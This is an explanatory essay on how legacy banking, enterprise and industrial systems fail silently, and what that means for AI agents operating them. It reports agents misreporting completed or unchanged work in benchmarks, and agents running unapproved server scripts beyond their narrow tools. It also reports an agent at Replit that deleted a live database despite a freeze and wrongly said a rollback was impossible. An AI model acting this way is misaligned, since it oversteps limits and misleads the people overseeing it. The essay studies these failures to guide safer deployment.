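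One more check might not have prevented the loss. A second technician could have noticed the missing server, as the SEC suggests, but might also have trusted the same misleading sign as the first. That happened to the staff who checked Citibank's Revlon payment.

But the objection doesn't affect the explanation of how the software failed. The moved counter, the reused flag and the rate of trading are facts about the software, and they would be the same if the firm had lost nothing. The work of Hager, the physicist at Tyler, is even firmer evidence because he could produce the fault on demand.

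Some of the criticism also came before the accidents. The SEC adopted its rule requiring brokers to have automatic limits on their orders in November 2010, as a reader called JC noted in a comment on Allspaw's article. Allspaw replied that the rule lets each firm decide which limits are appropriate, and that ten firms would give ten different answers. That is a fair point about where to set a limit, but Knight had already chosen $2 million for the account and had not connected that limit to any automatic control. In the Therac-25 case, Canada's radiation regulator wrote to AECL in November 1985, four months before the first Tyler accident. It wanted certain dose errors to shut the treatment down completely, so that an operator could not continue just by pressing P. AECL instead reduced the number of times an operator could press P from five to three.

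Allspaw agrees with the SEC on one point, that a firm's controls have to keep pace with its automation. This matters most for agents, because an owner who gives an agent a clerk's job may leave the controls unchanged.

### What an agent changes

An agent may take several seconds to decide what to do, longer than a clerk would, and then send all the keystrokes for a form in a fraction of a second. Operators at Tyler got inside the eight-second window only when they had become quick at the job and happened to make a particular correction. An agent that typed in bursts would be inside it every time it made that correction. A limit on typing speed would help, but someone has to know what limit is safe, and at Tyler nobody knew until two patients had received fatal doses. Some industrial controllers have a similar weakness and can fail under a routine network scan.

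Retries can multiply without anyone intending it. If a tool makes up to three attempts when a system fails to answer, and an agent calls that tool up to three times, a single phone top-up could go through nine times. Idempotent actions avoid this because repeating them changes nothing further, but neither the top-up nor the cash delivery in Horizon was idempotent.

The agent may also miss a clue that a person would notice. At Dalmellington the manager realised that something was wrong when the printer produced one receipt after another. An agent working from the screen would have seen only a request for confirmation. But before pressing Enter again, it could have searched the transaction log, which Fujitsu used to confirm the duplicates. A clerk with a queue of customers is unlikely to check the log every time, but an agent can if its instructions require it.

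Running several agents at once makes rare collisions much more likely. Two sessions working from the same list form one pair, but twenty sessions form 190. If each pair is equally likely to pick up the same item at the same moment, the risk is 190 times as high. Horizon's broken check remained in place because two counters seldom handled the same pouch. With twenty agents accepting deliveries, it might have failed on the first morning, and each duplicate would have looked like a clerk's mistake.

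Agents are also more likely to reach functions that people have stopped using. A new agent is more like the Chicago students than the Tyler operator because it has not learned the department's habits. It may follow a menu path from an old manual or fill in an optional field that clerks always leave blank. It can also start an old function by accident, as happened at Knight, where Power Peg started because an order arrived with a particular flag set. An owner can check the usage logs for functions that nobody has called in years and block them before the agent starts, though Knight's logs would have shown only that Power Peg was idle, not that it would no longer stop when it should.

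An agent assigned to Knight's automatic emails could have read all 97, with almost an hour and a half before the market opened. To understand why they mattered, it would have needed to know that Knight had stopped using Power Peg nine years earlier and that no orders should reach it.

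## Side effects that the interface does not show

When a screen displays RECORD SAVED, the system has accepted a request, but the screen usually doesn't show what the system does next. Saving the record may trigger a database rule that changes another record. An overnight job may turn the entry into a payment, or fail to. Another department's system may read the result a week later. A side effect is a change that an action causes beyond the intended one. Side effects cause many silent failures, which are wrong results that the system or the agent reports as successes.

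### The overnight batch at RBS

A batch scheduler is a program that queues a bank's overnight jobs and starts each one in the correct order. The day's processing is complete when every balance is final. In June 2012 this process broke down at the RBS Group, which owned Royal Bank of Scotland, NatWest and Ulster Bank. The Financial Conduct Authority described the failure in a November 2014 notice.

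On Sunday 17 June, the group's technology team upgraded the scheduler that NatWest and Ulster Bank shared. Computer Weekly's *Regulators fine Royal Bank of Scotland ₤56m for IT failure* identifies it as CA-7. During the first full run, on Monday night, the mainframe used more of its capacity than usual and slowed down, and several batches failed. Specialists reran them by typing in commands, and the whole batch finished that night. On Tuesday the team backed out the upgrade, restoring the old version.

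The team had tested returning to the old software, but only from the unpatched Version 2. The upgrade it installed, Version 2A, contained a patch and turned out to be incompatible with the old software. Many jobs never appeared in the queues, so the scheduler released incomplete batches. The tests had also used queues without a normal night's volume or mix of data.

Staff began loading the missing jobs by hand. By Wednesday morning they had largely finished NatWest's Tuesday batch, but not Ulster Bank's. By Thursday Ulster Bank was more than a day behind, and each new batch started before the previous one had finished. Files and jobs from several days were in the system together and interfered with one another, which made the repair harder and the backlog longer. This is the saturation that Woods describes, because the work no longer fitted into the night and each unfinished batch left less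 time for the next.

The team had stabilised NatWest's and RBS's batches by 25 June, but Ulster Bank's scheduler did not work fully until 10 July. Ulster Bank's customers in the Republic of Ireland waited until 16 July for full service, according to the Central Bank of Ireland. The failure also affected RBS's accounts, although they had a separate scheduler, because some updates needed information from the other two banks.

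Many of the screens kept working throughout. Cash machines were generally available, but they showed old balances because transactions were missing or duplicated. NatWest and Ulster Bank branches kept serving customers, although their transactions did not reach the central records. Card terminals authorised purchases against incorrect balances. An agent at a branch terminal could have entered deposits all day without seeing an error. It would have had to check the next morning whether the deposits had reached the customers' balances.

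The failure affected at least 6.5 million customers in the UK, a tenth of the population, and may have affected 635 of the group's systems. The Financial Conduct Authority fined the banks £42 million. The banking supervisor, the PRA (2014), fined them another £14 million and warned that the failure could have disrupted clearing, the process through which banks settle payments with each other.

RBS staff knew too little about how the parts of the group's systems depended on one another. Old equipment did not cause the failure, as the mainframe was less than five years old and the group spent more than £1 billion a year on system maintenance. In 2010, internal auditors reviewed the procedures for backing out scheduler changes. They noted that they could not fully test the controls because earlier back-outs had left too few records, but they omitted this from their final report. Ulster Bank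 gave its customers recovery dates that proved wrong because, as the Central Bank of Ireland found, it did not understand how RBS processed its transactions. After the failure, the group's board recorded in its minutes that "with hindsight, batch processing was taken for granted".

No AI agent took part in the events at RBS, but the Zowe demonstration included an agent handling failed overnight jobs. On the Monday night at RBS, rerunning the failed batches was the right repair. By Thursday, a job from the wrong day could have run without an error and still added to the confusion. An agent that treats each failed job as a separate task and checks only that it finishes would miss this.

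The group later limited how far such a failure could spread. According to RBS (2014), since March 2014 NatWest, RBS and Ulster Bank's businesses in Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland have each had their own scheduler, and the batch runs twice as fast as before.

### Rules that run when a record changes

In enterprise software, side effects can follow within seconds. ServiceNow, which companies use to manage IT requests, equipment and other internal services, lets each customer write business rules, which are scripts that run automatically when someone creates, changes or deletes a record. Customers also define workflows to handle multi-step processes. One rule can trigger another, so a single edit may change tables that the user never opened.

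*World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the company Skyfall AI, tested how agents cope with such chains. It used a developer copy of ServiceNow with more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows. Agents operated this copy through MCP tools, whose replies mainly report whether a call worked. In one example, a single update produced 88 recorded changes in four tables.

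The paper's main example concerns equipment that requires a security clearance. Company policy forbids giving an asset to a user whose clearance is too low. The agent knows the policy, but it does not know about two workflows:

- The clearance workflow runs whenever an asset changes hands. If the user now has more than three assets, it lowers the user's clearance by one level.
- The removal workflow runs whenever a user's clearance changes. It takes away any asset that requires a higher clearance than the user now has.

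Suppose that User X has clearance level 3 and already holds three assets that require only level 1. The agent must assign X two more, D and E, which both require level 3. (The levels are illustrative.) The agent checks X's clearance, finds it high enough and assigns D. The call succeeds. X now has four assets, so the clearance workflow lowers X to level 2, and the removal workflow takes D away.

The agent still treats X as level 3, so it assigns E. This call also succeeds, although it breaks the policy because X is now at level 2. X has four assets again, drops to level 1 and loses E. After two success messages, the agent reports that the job is done, but X has neither asset and has lost two levels of clearance.

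ServiceNow could enforce the policy with another rule. Gupta and colleagues argue that companies often don't write one, because such rules are expensive to set up and may apply only temporarily or in some departments. The company then relies on its staff to follow the policy, just as the designers of older systems relied on the operator.

### Two ways to count a success

*World of Workflows* contains 234 tasks. In 50 of them, the agent has to carry out a job that takes 13 actions on average. In another 50, it reads a record of past actions and has to name the policy that was broken and the action that broke it. The remaining 134 test prediction. In half of these, the model predicts the database changes that a series of actions will cause, and in the other half it works out the actions from the changes.

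Agents get two scores on the 50 jobs. Task success is the share of jobs in which the final state of the database meets the goal or the agent correctly reports that the job is impossible. Task success under constraint is the share of jobs in which the agent does this without breaking any policy along the way.

Each model attempted the jobs under two conditions. In one, it received only the ordinary replies from the tools, and in the other it also received a log of the resulting database changes, which listed the table, field, old value and new value.

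| Model | Success, ordinary replies | Success without a violation, ordinary replies | Success, with log | Success without a violation, with log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 32% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 42% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 58% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 36% | 14% |

With ordinary replies, GPT-5.1 completed 11 of the 50 jobs but broke a policy in ten of those 11. Its 2% is the one remaining job, so the differences between 2%, 4% and 6% mean very little. The 50 jobs are five variants of each of ten templates, so the sample is effectively smaller than 50.

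Across 200 attempts by the four models, the log raised the number of jobs completed without a violation from 10 to 37. The number completed with a violation fell only from 49 to 47. An owner who checked only whether the goal was met would have accepted the jobs with violations too.

These rates do not measure how often agents break policies in ordinary work, because experts designed the jobs so that a reasonable step would set off a hidden violation. The agents also had to follow a prescribed order of steps rather than go straight to the end result, which gave them fewer ways to avoid the violation. A clerk who did not know about the clearance workflow would probably have made the same mistake. But the agents also failed where caution alone would have helped. Some jobs could not be completed without breaking a policy, and although the agents had instructions to report such cases, none of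 the models correctly identified one.

The prediction tasks measure whether a model can anticipate side effects. The score is the number of changes the model predicts correctly, divided by the number of different changes that either occurred or appeared in its prediction. If an action causes ten changes and the model predicts six of them, plus two that never happen, it scores 6 out of 12, or 50%. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged between 18% and 22%, and the best result for a single action was 32%. The marking was strict, since a model that predicted "0" where the database stored "False" got no credit, so the scores somewhat understate what the models understood.

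### Newer models and similar tests

The models in the table date from late 2025. Nobody appears to have published the two job scores for newer ones, but *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* (Sethumadhavan Nair, Bechard and colleagues, 2026) repeated the prediction part of the benchmark at ServiceNow. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 40% for a single action, compared with 32% for the best of the earlier models. Over a series of five actions, the best score was only 13%. When models could look up the active rules and records before answering, the best scores rose to 45% for a single action and 20% for five.

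The closest comparison for whole jobs is Artificial Analysis (2026), which ran 657 office tasks across 40 simulated applications in July and measured the share of objectives each model completed without violating a guardrail. Claude Fable 5 scored 48.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 42.1%. These scores are much higher than those of the late 2025 models, but they count individual objectives within a task, and simulated applications may not contain long chains of hidden rules. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

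Other tests from 2026 found silent failures in simpler work. *OfficePrism* (2026) describes an agent that had to turn off a user's automatic email reply. The agent's report looked correct, but it had stored the setting as the wrong data type, which only a database check could reveal. In *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), one model invented a user's ID, so the assignment it was trying to make never took effect. Another reported that it had changed an assignment when the field had not changed. When an update failed, some agents created a new record instead, and the result could look consistent but belong to the wrong object.

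An agent can also get the right answer but leave changes in the system. In the ServiceNow tests by Bechard and colleagues, agents with a narrow set of tools sometimes needed data that no tool offered. On 12 tasks, the agent got the data by creating and running a script on the server. A company that chose narrow tools to limit what the agent could do would not expect it to add code to the platform. The researchers searched the agents' requests for signs of unintended changes to the platform, but did not measure its final state.

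The most thorough way to find such changes is to compare the whole database with what it should contain. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) does this for 507 business cases, so an agent fails if it creates a duplicate ticket or alters an unrelated record. Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter then it kept acting*, which draws on 16,680 runs in enterprise systems, recommends watching for duplicates, reversed values and extra records. Toloka sells evaluation services, so it stands to gain from this advice, but its list matches the errors that other tests found.

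Toloka also recommends checking the final state instead of relying on read-backs. A read-back is a query made after an action to check what the system recorded. In the clearance example, reading back asset D would show that X no longer had it, if the removal workflow had already run. It would not show X's lower clearance, because that is in a different record.

### Missing information or weak reasoning

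These failures may happen because the agent lacks the information it needs, or because it has the information but fails to work out what follows from it. An owner can supply missing information by giving the agent logs and rules, but fixing faulty reasoning requires a better model or a simpler job.

There is a strong case that missing information limits how well models predict side effects. A model that doesn't know a company's rules cannot deduce that a fourth laptop lowers someone's clearance. Sethumadhavan Nair and colleagues isolated this effect with invented database tables that the models could not have seen in training. On the same kind of score as before, leading models predicted about 10% of the changes without the rules and about 40% with the relevant rules in the prompt. For changes that spread to other tables, six of the seven models tested without the rules scored zero, even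 though this part of the test asked only which fields would change, not their new values.

Logs helped for the same reason. When models had to name a broken policy, their accuracy was 4% to 6% with ordinary replies and 24% to 42% with the log.

But in every case, most of the jobs still failed on the stricter score. Gupta and colleagues take this as evidence of weak reasoning, and they found that agents lost track of users and assets as the changes accumulated. However, the log arrived only after each action, and it showed what had changed but not the rule responsible. An agent had to assign D before it could learn that X's clearance had dropped. A careful agent would then have stopped before assigning E and tried to restore D. The agents generally did not try to reverse a violation, so they also made poor use of the information they did have.

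Long logs were another obstacle. When a record contained only one violation, models with the log named it correctly in 70% to 80% of cases. These records averaged 53,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. The models did much worse on records with several connected violations, which averaged 109,000 tokens. Gupta and colleagues suspect that models lose the connection between an early rule and a late violation. Newer models may handle long logs better, but the longer records also required more steps of reasoning, and the test does not separate the effect of length from that of the extra reasoning.

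Sethumadhavan Nair and colleagues provide clearer evidence of weak reasoning, because they gave the models every relevant rule and the models still scored only about 40%. In one of the two cases they examined in detail, a user marks a supplier's invoice as fully matched, which triggers six rules and 44 changes, including a new payment record. The model predicted 22 changes, of which 15 were correct. It found 75% of the changes made by the early rules but only 11% of those made by the later ones. It missed the payment, even though the rule that creates it was in the prompt. An agent with the same weakness could start a payment while intending only to update a status.

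Two cases are too few to show how common each error is, but the overall scores support the same conclusion. Models predict almost nothing about an unfamiliar system because they lack its rules, and much of what they still miss once they have the rules is due to weak reasoning. A better model can reduce the reasoning errors, but the system's owner still has to supply the rules.

An agent can learn a system's hidden side effects by experimenting before it starts work. *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (Mishra, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a small ServiceNow environment built with nine tables and 25 hidden rules. The agent changed records, observed what else changed, and wrote down the rules it inferred, which it then used to predict the effects of new actions. Its predictions scored between 76% and 90% across three models, compared with 69% to 83%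 for an agent that looked up the rules afresh for every question.

This result is encouraging, but the setting was much easier than most legacy systems. It had few rules, each with a predictable effect, and both agents could read the rules' definitions. A bank's rules may be spread across programs and overnight jobs that the agent has no permission to read. The agent also needed between 91 and 480 trial actions, each with its own side effects, so the system's owner would have to provide a test copy. The agent could not learn about the overnight jobs from a copy that left them out.

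Rules also change after the agent has learned them. Mishra and colleagues changed one rule, then added another and later removed a third, without telling the agent. With all three models, the agent noticed the changed rule and the new one, but it never noticed the removal. It kept the removed rule in its notes even after editing the fields that used to trigger it, seeing no effect, and reading a list of active rules that no longer included it.

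Mishra and colleagues explain that an agent looks for a cause when it sees an unexpected value, but a missing effect gives it nothing to explain. Their agent never compared its observations with its predictions, although such a comparison can warn of a problem. In *Beyond Approved Actions*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a related check. Before an agent can continue, their software compares the lasting changes in the system with those the application approved. At RBS, too, the back-out went wrong because jobs were missing from the queues, which an agent looking only for failed jobs could have overlooked.

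## Industrial control systems

Most errors in banks and enterprise software damaged records, which staff could correct afterwards. A control system acts on physical equipment, so a wrong value can move a robot arm or shut a gas pipeline before anyone notices it. The US standards institute NIST gives separate guidance for this equipment in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* because of the equipment's particular performance, reliability and safety requirements.

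Timing is one difficulty for AI agents that operate industrial control systems. A programmable logic controller with a 20-millisecond cycle updates its outputs 250 times while an agent spends five seconds choosing an action. A one-second delay that would only annoy the user of an office program may let a tank overflow if it keeps a valve from closing on time.

Control equipment also has little spare capacity. Its processors are typically generations out of date because owners keep it much longer than office computers, according to *Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems* (Duggan, 2005), a report from Sandia National Laboratories in the US. Much of it runs on old, slow networks that a burst of traffic can overwhelm. Duggan adds that staff can usually restart or replace an office system with little interruption, whereas a control system may be running a physical process at the time.

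### Queries that stop equipment

A ping sweep sends a short message to every address on a network and lists the devices that reply. It changes no settings, and administrators of office networks use it routinely. Duggan describes a ping sweep on a network that controlled nine-foot robot arms. One arm, whose controller was on standby, started up and swung through about 180 degrees, but the person in the room happened to be out of reach.

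At a chip factory, a ping sweep meant only to list the devices on the network froze a system that controlled production, which ruined $50,000 worth of wafers. In another case, a gas utility hired consultants to test the security of its office network. The consultants strayed into a part of the network that connected directly to the SCADA system and locked up that system, so the utility could not send gas through its pipelines for four hours.

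Duggan gives no dates, company names or technical causes for these incidents. The incidents are evidence that a scan can stop such equipment, but not of how often it happens.

Duggan's general explanation is that ordinary use leaves faults undiscovered. For twenty years, a controller may receive only the few kinds of message that its control room sends. Sloppy programming in the code that handles other messages can go unnoticed until a scanner tries them all.

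To avoid setting off such faults, Duggan lists safer ways for security testers to get the same information.

| What the tester needs to know | Usual method on an office network | Safer methods for a control system |
|---|---|---|
| Which devices are on the network | Ping sweep | Read the address tables in switches and routers, trace the cables, or listen to existing traffic |
| Which services each device offers | Port scan, which tries the device's connection points one by one | List the open ports on the device itself, or scan a duplicate |
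| Which known flaws those services have | Automated vulnerability scan | Read the software version on the device and look it up in a public list of flaws, or scan a duplicate |

The safer methods send no test traffic across the working network. They take more effort, but that matters less when an agent does the work than when a consultant charges by the hour. Duggan also recommends that the plant's operators know when a test is under way and that, if manual control is possible, someone who can take over is present.

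An agent on an unfamiliar network could easily begin with a ping sweep, because it needs to find out which devices are there and the command looks harmless. The Zowe server for mainframes classifies read operations as safe. On the robot network, the same rule would have allowed the ping sweep that moved the arm.

On 19 August 2006, both pumps that circulate water through the Unit 3 reactor at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama stopped. This left the reactor at high power with little flow, a condition in which it can become unstable, and the operators shut it down by hand as their procedures required. According to a notice that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sent to other plants (NRC, 2007), the controllers that set the pumps' speed had stopped responding because of excessive traffic on the plant's internal network.

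Some messages on such a network go to every device at once, and each device has to spend time reading them, even if they are meant for another device. With enough of these messages, a device responds late or locks up. Plant staff tested the pump controllers and reproduced the failure. They also found that the existing network could carry enough traffic to cause it without exceeding its own limit of 10 megabits a second.

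Nobody established where the traffic came from. A controller in the plant's water treatment system failed at the same moment and may have flooded the network, although information from its manufacturer suggested that the traffic more likely caused its failure too. In a July letter, NRC (2007) ruled out a cyber attack because the control network had no connection to networks outside the plant, and noted that all the safety systems had worked. The plant disconnected the pump controllers from the network before restarting the reactor, and later installed firewalls that limit the traffic reaching them.

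An agent can add to a controller's load with ordinary requests. A person at a control screen might look at a few dozen values an hour, while an agent could request hundreds every second. If the controller slows down and the agent repeats its unanswered requests, traffic grows just as the controller is running out of capacity.

### The restart at Hatch

At the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia, an update to an office computer led to a reactor shutdown on 7 March 2008. The computer exchanged data with a machine on the control network. The engineer who installed the update did not know that restarting one would force a reset of the other, according to The Washington Post (2008). Staff looking for security weaknesses had already found the two-way connection but had not yet removed it.

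NRC's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008) records that Unit 2 was at full power when it lost its feedwater, the supply that replaces water boiled off in the reactor. The water level dropped to about 60 inches below the zero mark on the gauge, still some 90 inches above the fuel. Emergency pumps started automatically and restored the level, though the flow from one of the pump systems was unsteady until operators took manual control. Press coverage at the time instead explained the shutdown as a misreading, saying that the reset had wiped some data and the safety systems had mistaken the missing values for a fall in cooling water.

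The Hatch plant filed that report within hours, while it was still investigating why the feedwater had stopped. The two accounts are compatible if the missing data disrupted the feedwater controls rather than the safety systems. The controls could then have cut off the supply, and the safety systems would have responded correctly to a real shortage. This is an inference. The Hatch incident is often retold as a case of a safety system treating missing data as real data, but it is weaker evidence of that than the retellings suggest.

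An agent can easily mistake a placeholder for a measurement, because a controller's memory always holds some number for each reading. After a reset that number is often zero, which can also be a valid flow or water level. Citigroup's order system similarly used -1 in May 2022 in place of a share index price it didn't have. An agent that receives only a number can't tell whether it is a measurement or a placeholder unless the system also supplies the reading's age and status.

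The connection between the two computers is well established. It is a side effect like those found in ServiceNow, but this one involves a reactor. An agent that maintains office computers might receive a routine job to install an update and restart a machine. If the job description did not mention the control network, the agent would have even less reason than the engineer to suspect a connection. Plant staff later removed the physical network links between the affected machines so that nobody has to remember the danger.

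### The alarms that stopped in Ohio

On 14 August 2003, a power failure that began in Ohio spread to eight US states and Canada. It was the largest outage in North American history, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*. The official investigation, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, traces how the utility FirstEnergy lost track of its power lines.

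FirstEnergy's control room relied on an energy management system from 1995. It collected readings from the grid and raised an alarm whenever a line failed or a value passed its limit. Shortly after 14:14, the alarm software stalled while processing one event, and new data piled up until its buffers overflowed. The rest of the system generally kept collecting valid readings, but the operators received no more alarms. They weren't warned of the software's failure because FirstEnergy had no alarm for it.

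At 14:41 the main server failed, and the system automatically moved the server's programs to a backup. The alarm software was still stalled after the move, which caused the backup to fail 13 minutes later. With both servers down, screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds could take up to 59 seconds to refresh.

The failures triggered automatic pages to the IT staff, who began repairs but did not tell the operators. At 15:08 they finished restarting the main server. Its diagnostics showed all the expected programs running, and the IT staff believed they had fixed the problem and did not ask the control room whether alarms were arriving again. The alarm software was running but still frozen. An agent that did the same repair and relied on the same diagnostics would also have missed this.

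Three high-voltage lines failed between 15:05 and 15:41 after touching overgrown trees. The operators had several clues. A neighbouring utility, AEP, had called at 14:32 about an earlier brief fault on one of these lines, but the FirstEnergy operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant. Staff at a nuclear plant called about what looked like failed lines nearby. Paper charts in the control room kept scrolling while their pens drew flat lines at the last valid reading, and the task force found no sign that anyone noticed. Experienced operators can spot a frozen display, but it is unsafe to assume they will.

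An operator told the IT staff about the missing alarms at 15:42, nearly an hour and a half after they had stopped. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by the power industry's reliability organisation, holds the operators partly responsible for not recognising the failure sooner. That criticism benefits from hindsight, because even a working system might have raised few alarms on a quiet afternoon. One operator's log mentions lost alarms at 14:14, but investigators could not tell whether the operator wrote the entry then or later.

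The alarm failure deprived FirstEnergy of the chance to respond when the lines went down, though it did not cause them to go down. Investigators concluded that the company could have prevented the wider blackout by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland. They did not know at first why the software had stalled. CRN's *Software Bug Blamed For Blackout Alarm Failure* reports that the manufacturer, General Electric, later developed fixes, which FirstEnergy installed. The alarm software had failed before, but FirstEnergy's staff had never seen it fail in this way.

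### Where government agencies expect AI

In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner bodies, including Australia's and the UK's cybersecurity centres, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, a guide for owners of industrial control systems. It uses the Purdue Model, a standard way of dividing a plant's computers into levels, to describe where different kinds of AI belong.

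| Level | Equipment | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, motors and valves | Supplying data to train models |
| 1 | Controllers | Small predictive models that detect anomalies or balance loads |
| 2 | SCADA systems and control screens | Predictive models that warn operators of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Site-wide systems, such as stores of past readings | Predicting maintenance needs and advising operators |
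| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that improve business processes or analyse exported data |

A predictive model in this sense is narrow, trained to estimate, for example, when a bearing will wear out. The agencies describe language models as typically used at levels 4 and 5. This describes normal practice and does not prohibit their use at lower levels.

Their advice on safety is stronger. They write that systems such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because AI can be unreliable and can invent plausible data. Safety here means preventing physical harm to people and property. The wording leaves a little room for exceptions, and it does not cover decisions such as choosing the pump that uses less energy. But safety and energy decisions are hard to separate in a plant, since an energy-saving setting can push a tank towards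 its pressure limit.

The agencies advise owners to limit what AI can control without a person in the loop. They also warn that when AI controls equipment directly, problems can grow before operators notice them. An approval step therefore helps only if the process is slow enough for the person to understand what they are approving.

The agencies prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI system and the AI system has no standing access to the control network. Such a design would have helped in several of the cases above. A clumsy query would reach only the exported data and could not freeze a controller. At Hatch, a one-way link would have prevented an office computer from resetting a machine on the control side.

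An outside agent might have helped in Ohio. While FirstEnergy's alarms were down, its system kept sending accurate data to AEP and to MISO, the regional grid coordinator. An agent reading that data could have noticed the failed lines. But an export can also stall, and an agent that kept reading the last values would be in the same position as the operators watching the flat charts.

An agent on the far side of a one-way link cannot operate anything, so an owner who wants it to act has to give up some of the link's protection. In that case, the agencies want the plant to switch to ordinary automation or manual control when performance falls below a set threshold. The old control program therefore has to stay installed and maintained, and staff have to practise running the plant without the agent. Keeping the equipment safe during the switch is a separate problem, since each process has its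 own safe state.

The advice is voluntary. BP, Cisco and several security companies contributed, but the agencies relied on judgement rather than trials of language models in plants. In a summary, NSA (2025), one of the partner bodies, tells owners to add AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks. The agencies could reasonably revise the limits as trials produce evidence.

### Products and experiments in 2026

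Vendors have kept moving AI closer to the equipment. In September 2026, ControlRooms launched four agents for energy and chemical plants. They learn how thousands of readings normally vary together, look for departures before conventional alarms go off, and help staff find the cause. *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*, the company's announcement on Chemical Online, presents the product as an addition to fixed alarm limits. The agents support the operators, much as the agencies envisage at level 3.

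Cassels (2026) reports in *Emerson adds AI agents to engineering, production software* that Emerson, a large maker of control systems, is adding agents to its engineering and production software. Honeywell's ambitions go further. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) announced a product intended to run control room operations autonomously for the plastics producer Borouge International. A control room's screens are at level 2, well below the levels where the agencies expect language models. Whether the product conflicts with the agencies' advice depends on what kind of model makes the decisions and which decisions a person must approve.

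Announcements like these indicate what vendors want to sell but are poor evidence of how well it works. A plant owner would need to know how often the system missed faults or raised false alarms, and what happened when it stopped receiving data.

Researchers have tested agents that issue control commands themselves. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes two stages of this work. In the first, agents could produce flexible production plans but could not react when conditions changed during a run. In the second, software called a Data Observer monitored signals from controllers and robots and translated them into descriptions of events, such as a part arriving at a station. Each agent received the events relevant to its role and responded with commands in a fixed format. The researchers tested whether this was feasible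 in a modular production system.

The fixed format prevents malformed commands, but a well-formed command can still be wrong. The design also shares a weakness with FirstEnergy's control room. If the Data Observer stalled, the agents would receive no events, and they would need another way to tell the stall from a quiet production line.

A plant keeps changing while an agent works out how to recover from a fault, so a plan that was correct when the agent started may be wrong by the time it finishes. *From Detection to Action* (2026) examines whether agents can write a recovery plan for a process plant, validate it before carrying it out and finish within a reasonable time. Validation makes a bad plan less likely, but it also gives the plant more time to change.

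Agents can also write the programs that controllers run. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 100 tasks in moving machinery and handling materials. It runs each program against a simulated plant that responds to the program's commands and sends back sensor readings. Like *World of Workflows*, it scores task completion and safety rule violations separately.

Kim and colleagues also measure what they call the execution gap. They first check whether each program has the required form and the right inputs and outputs. They then test the passing programs in simulation, and the gap is the share of those test cases in which a program fails the task or breaks a safety rule. An owner who accepts a program because it loads and connects properly risks these failures. For example, the simulation can reveal a conveyor that starts before a gripper has let go, which a check of the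 program's form would miss.

### The case for more autonomy

ControlRooms argues, as part of its sales pitch, that plants are losing critical knowledge as their most experienced operators retire. A plant without these veterans may have to choose between an agent and a new recruit, and it would then be unfair to compare the agent with an operator who has twenty years' experience.

Operators also have more to watch than they can manage. Running a large chemical plant involves thousands of decisions about temperatures, raw materials and energy use, according to Evonik, a chemical company that uses AI to save energy in its plants. MIT Technology Review Insights' *Pairing industrial AI autonomy and human control* (2026), which the software vendor AVEVA sponsored, points out that the first signs of failing equipment are often barely perceptible.

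The 2003 blackout supports this argument better than any of the vendors' material. The task force considered it humanly impossible to follow everything on a power system at once. At about 15:00, MISO's software listed several hundred potential violations of the grid's limits. MISO also received alarms about FirstEnergy's equipment, but its staff had to look up which line each alarm referred to, and they missed the alarms. An agent could have looked up every line, compared the results with AEP's phone calls and told FirstEnergy that its picture of the grid was wrong.

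There is less evidence for letting an agent act alone than for having it monitor systems and advise operators. The remedy in Ohio was to cut off customers around Cleveland, and an agent with the power to do that could cause a blackout in response to a false alarm. About 36 minutes passed between the first and third line failures, which would have been long enough for an agent to explain the problem and for an operator to decide what to do. When seconds matter, as when the water level fell at Hatch, plants already have conventional automation that engineers can test against a fixed set of conditions.

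Autonomy would be more attractive for faults that develop over a minute or two, too fast for a discussion, and that vary too much for a fixed rule to handle. *From Detection to Action* examines this kind of fault. It is also the kind for which an owner would most want results from a realistic simulation before connecting an agent to the plant.

CISA and its partners warn that operators who rely heavily on AI may lose the skill to run equipment by hand. They suggest training staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses. Without such training, an operator who has spent five years approving an agent's suggestions may be unable to run the plant manually if the agent fails.

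## Incidents involving AI agents

AI agents have now damaged live systems too, although none were involved in the live failures described so far. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 show how, though in one the agent only gave advice. For each case, the owner of an old system would want to know what state the system was in, what warning sign was available, what the agent did and which safeguard was missing. None of the four involved a mainframe, an ERP system or a plant, so they are better evidence about agents than about legacy software.

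### A deleted database at Replit

Replit is an online service whose agent builds and runs software from plain-language requests. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying it out on a new application that already had a live database. Lemkin had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it deleted the database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

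When Lemkin questioned it, the agent replied that it had panicked after its queries came back empty. This reply is weak evidence of what happened, because a language model's explanation for an action can be plausible without reflecting the actual cause. The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the data, but he then used one to restore it. If the queries did come back empty, the agent had a good reason to stop. An empty result can mean that a table has no records, or that the query went to the wrong database or contained a wrong name, as in Horizon's check for duplicate deliveries. A second query, such as a count of all records, would have helped to distinguish these cases.

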